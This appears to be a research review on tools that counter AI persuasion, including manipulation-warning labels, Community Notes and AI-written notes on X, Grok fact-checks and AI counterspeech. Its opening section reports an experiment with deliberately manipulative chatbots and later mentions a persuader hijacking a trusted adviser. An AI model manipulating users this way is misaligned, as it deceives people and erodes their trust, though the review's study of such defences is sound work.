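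The 78% is probably near the upper limit of what such labels can do, because the labels came from the manipulative AI's own plans. Before each reply, the AI recorded the tactic it meant to use, and the interface displayed that record, which a real manipulator would not supply. When the researchers instead had a language model identify the tactics from the text, its labels hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. Wachowiak and colleagues' second adviser worked from the conversation alone and still helped, perhaps because telling someone to be careful is easier than naming the exact tactic.

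Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how often the interface would cast suspicion on honest advice. After the researchers revealed the deception, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used the interface.

Users may also get used to the labels, as they do with computer security alerts. In interviews during design, people expected repeated warnings to become a burden, so the final version interrupts once and makes later explanations optional. Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot", in which the labels might reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a chatbot they ought to leave.

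### Corrections attached to public posts

Community Notes has for several years shown X users corrections they didn't ask for. X shows a volunteer's note under a post only if other volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from 2023 that had a proposed note. They compared each post that received a visible note with a weighted mixture of posts that had spread in the same way until then but never received one.

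| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The columns differ because notes appeared late. A note nearly halved a post's later reposts, but only about a quarter of its reposts were still to come by then (11.6 ÷ 46.1). X displayed notes on just 16.9% of the posts in the sample. If those posts drew a typical number of reposts, notes prevented about 2% of all reposts in the sample (11.6% × 16.9%).

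Other estimates differ. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), one research team first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average and later found no effect on engagement. Slaughter and colleagues probably have the more reliable figures, because they recorded each post's numbers every five minutes and closely matched its earlier history.

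*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that 99.4% of 1,841 misleading posts had a fact-checking comment before anyone created the official note, so the delay doesn't come from a shortage of people willing to object. Those comments were among hundreds of others, where few readers would find them.

The notes that X displays are usually accurate, at least those about COVID-19 vaccines. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of them accurate. Notes seem to have less effect on the people whose posts they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in what these people posted afterwards.

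### When AI writes the notes

X has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025, so Community Notes is a practical test of what happens when corrections become easy to produce. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86%. They work on the programme at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI, so much of the increase covers posts that human writers had not written notes on.

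Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all found the AI's notes more helpful on average. Yet X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes. AI writers could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to appear later and get fewer ratings.

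*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street, reports the opposite ranking, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But R Street compared all notes on all posts, and AI writers mostly work on posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer because it uses AI and human notes on the same posts.

AI has done little to shorten the wait for a verdict on a note. In R Street's data, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, because volunteers still have to read and rate both. Most notes of either kind never get enough ratings. Writing a counterargument now takes almost no effort, but getting people with different views to check it takes as much as before.

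### Answers from Grok

Grok's public answers arrive within seconds, and other people reading the thread see them without asking. *Fact-check?* compared these answers with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that users questioned in early 2026. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note.

Grok's answers are informative but not fully reliable. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts from 2025, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. Many of the posts apparently had no clear answer. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts they both rated. Even so, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

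Most people do not yet use Grok habitually. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that 76.8% of those who called on it over nearly three months did so just once. Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, the slower system. According to the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests for notes, new notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend after Grok's launch. If Grok caused that fall, a private answer for one reader sometimes replaced a note that every reader would have seen.

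Community Notes also has a built-in bias toward doubt. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, but X never displays such notes. Of the questioned posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true, so about half of these doubts concerned posts that were probably accurate, and no visible note could confirm them. Displaying only notes that mark posts as misleading may lower belief in false claims, but it can't help people who wrongly reject true ones, which is already the more common mistake.

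### AI replies to harmful posts

Counterspeech means replies that challenge hateful or misleading posts. AI can write millions of these replies and adapt each to the person it is answering. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of producing replies to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. Giving the model the preceding conversation and the user's past comments made its replies seem more suitable and persuasive, but several other forms of tailoring made them seem worse than generic replies.

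These were the opinions of paid raters, not of the people who had written the toxic comments, and the model dates from 2023. Evidence on actual behaviour is less encouraging. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which AI replies tailored to hateful posts made the people who wrote them more toxic, while generic warnings about consequences reduced later hateful posting. An older review, *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), also found mixed results, and in some cases counterspeech encouraged more hate.

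People who write hateful posts are unusually hard to persuade, and being corrected in public by a machine probably humiliates them. Other readers may react differently. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from an AI bot moved closer to the truth than a control group did. This fits Mill's expectation that open argument helps bystanders more than partisans.

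AI could instead help people write their own replies. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) had 550 people reply to two posts sceptical of vaccines, either alone or with one of three AI writing tools. People with AI help rated their replies as more effective (6.0 to 6.2 out of 7, against 5.7) but felt the tone was less their own (5.7 to 5.8, against 6.3). They were no more willing to post their replies publicly. The researchers did not test whether the replies changed readers' minds.

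Li and colleagues object to fully automatic replies on principle, because they regard counterspeech as an exercise of people's own judgement and voice, which they think bots would undermine. They also cite research in which vaccine-sceptical posts that were not factually wrong did 46 times as much to spread scepticism as posts that fact-checkers had flagged. Notes that target false statements will miss most of that material. A reply can supply the missing context if its author knows what is missing.

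### Who runs the second system

Unrequested corrections give power to whoever decides when to send them. On X, one company runs the network, the chatbot that answers fact-check requests and the most productive AI writer of Community Notes. That AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. In May, Indicator found that eight AI contributors together wrote just over half of all visible notes.

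Community Notes has safeguards that a private assistant lacks. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear, the ratings are public, and the company has published the code for its writer and for the scoring. But SpaceXAI trained the writer on what raters had found helpful, and the writer submits the drafts it predicts they will approve. The UK researchers used a similar method to make chatbots more persuasive. Requiring approval from raters who usually disagree probably limits political slant, but it doesn't test accuracy. Miller and colleagues judge their writer by ratings alone.

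The operator's reputation also matters. In the survey experiment, people's responses to a fact-check depended on which party they supported when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A correction from a distrusted company may therefore do little to offset AI persuasion among the people who most need it.

A second adviser in private conversations would raise these problems without the public record. It has to read everything the user writes, which means sending that text elsewhere unless the adviser runs on the user's own device. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that it may also be quicker to suspect some values or groups of people than others. Participants in their study rated their trust in the adviser at 3.9 out of 5 after four short tasks, so users would listen to a persuader who gained control of such an adviser.

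### Correction as persuasion

A user might fairly object that an unrequested correction is itself persuasion, because it is meant to change a belief. In the investment task, the second adviser talked some people out of good advice, which is the harm it was supposed to prevent.

The objection is weaker when the correction is open about its purpose and gives reasons the user can check, as a note with a link to official statistics does. A user who accepts a message that merely calls the other adviser manipulative is swapping one authority for another. Specific counterarguments are therefore easier to defend than such warnings, although they are harder to produce and take longer to read.

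Users could also agree to counterarguments in advance by switching on a second adviser before they meet any persuader. That one choice would cover every later conversation, and nobody would have influenced it yet. But the people who do this will probably be the cautious ones, whom a persuader would have moved least. A phone maker could reach everyone else by switching the adviser on for all its customers, but the company would then decide which advisers to treat as suspect.
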